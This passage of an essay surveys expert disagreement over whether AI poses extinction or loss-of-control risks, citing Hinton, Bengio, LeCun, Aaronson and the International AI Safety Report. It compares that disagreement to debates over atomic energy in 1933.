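Other experts remain unconvinced. LeCun has called the fear of extinction preposterous, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that ordinary safety engineering and regulation can manage the dangers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, praises its clarity but is much less confident than they are. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs for some thirty governments, found in January 2025 that some experts consider losing control of AI implausible, some likely, and others unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. Its second edition, in February 2026, still described them as divided.

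Both warnings about AI and scepticism about it can serve the speaker's interests. The *Nature* editorial suggested that talk of all-powerful machines helps technology companies attract investment and avoid regulation. That could explain why a company head gives warnings, but not why Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. Among the sceptics, LeCun runs a company that depends on language models falling short.

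Experts disagreed about atomic energy even in 1933. An UnHerd article describes a hypothetical educated reader of the time who found Frederick Soddy on one side and Rutherford on the other, and had no easy way to choose between them. Readers today face a similar choice about AI. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun disagree despite having shared a Turing Award, so deferring to the most distinguished expert does not settle the question.
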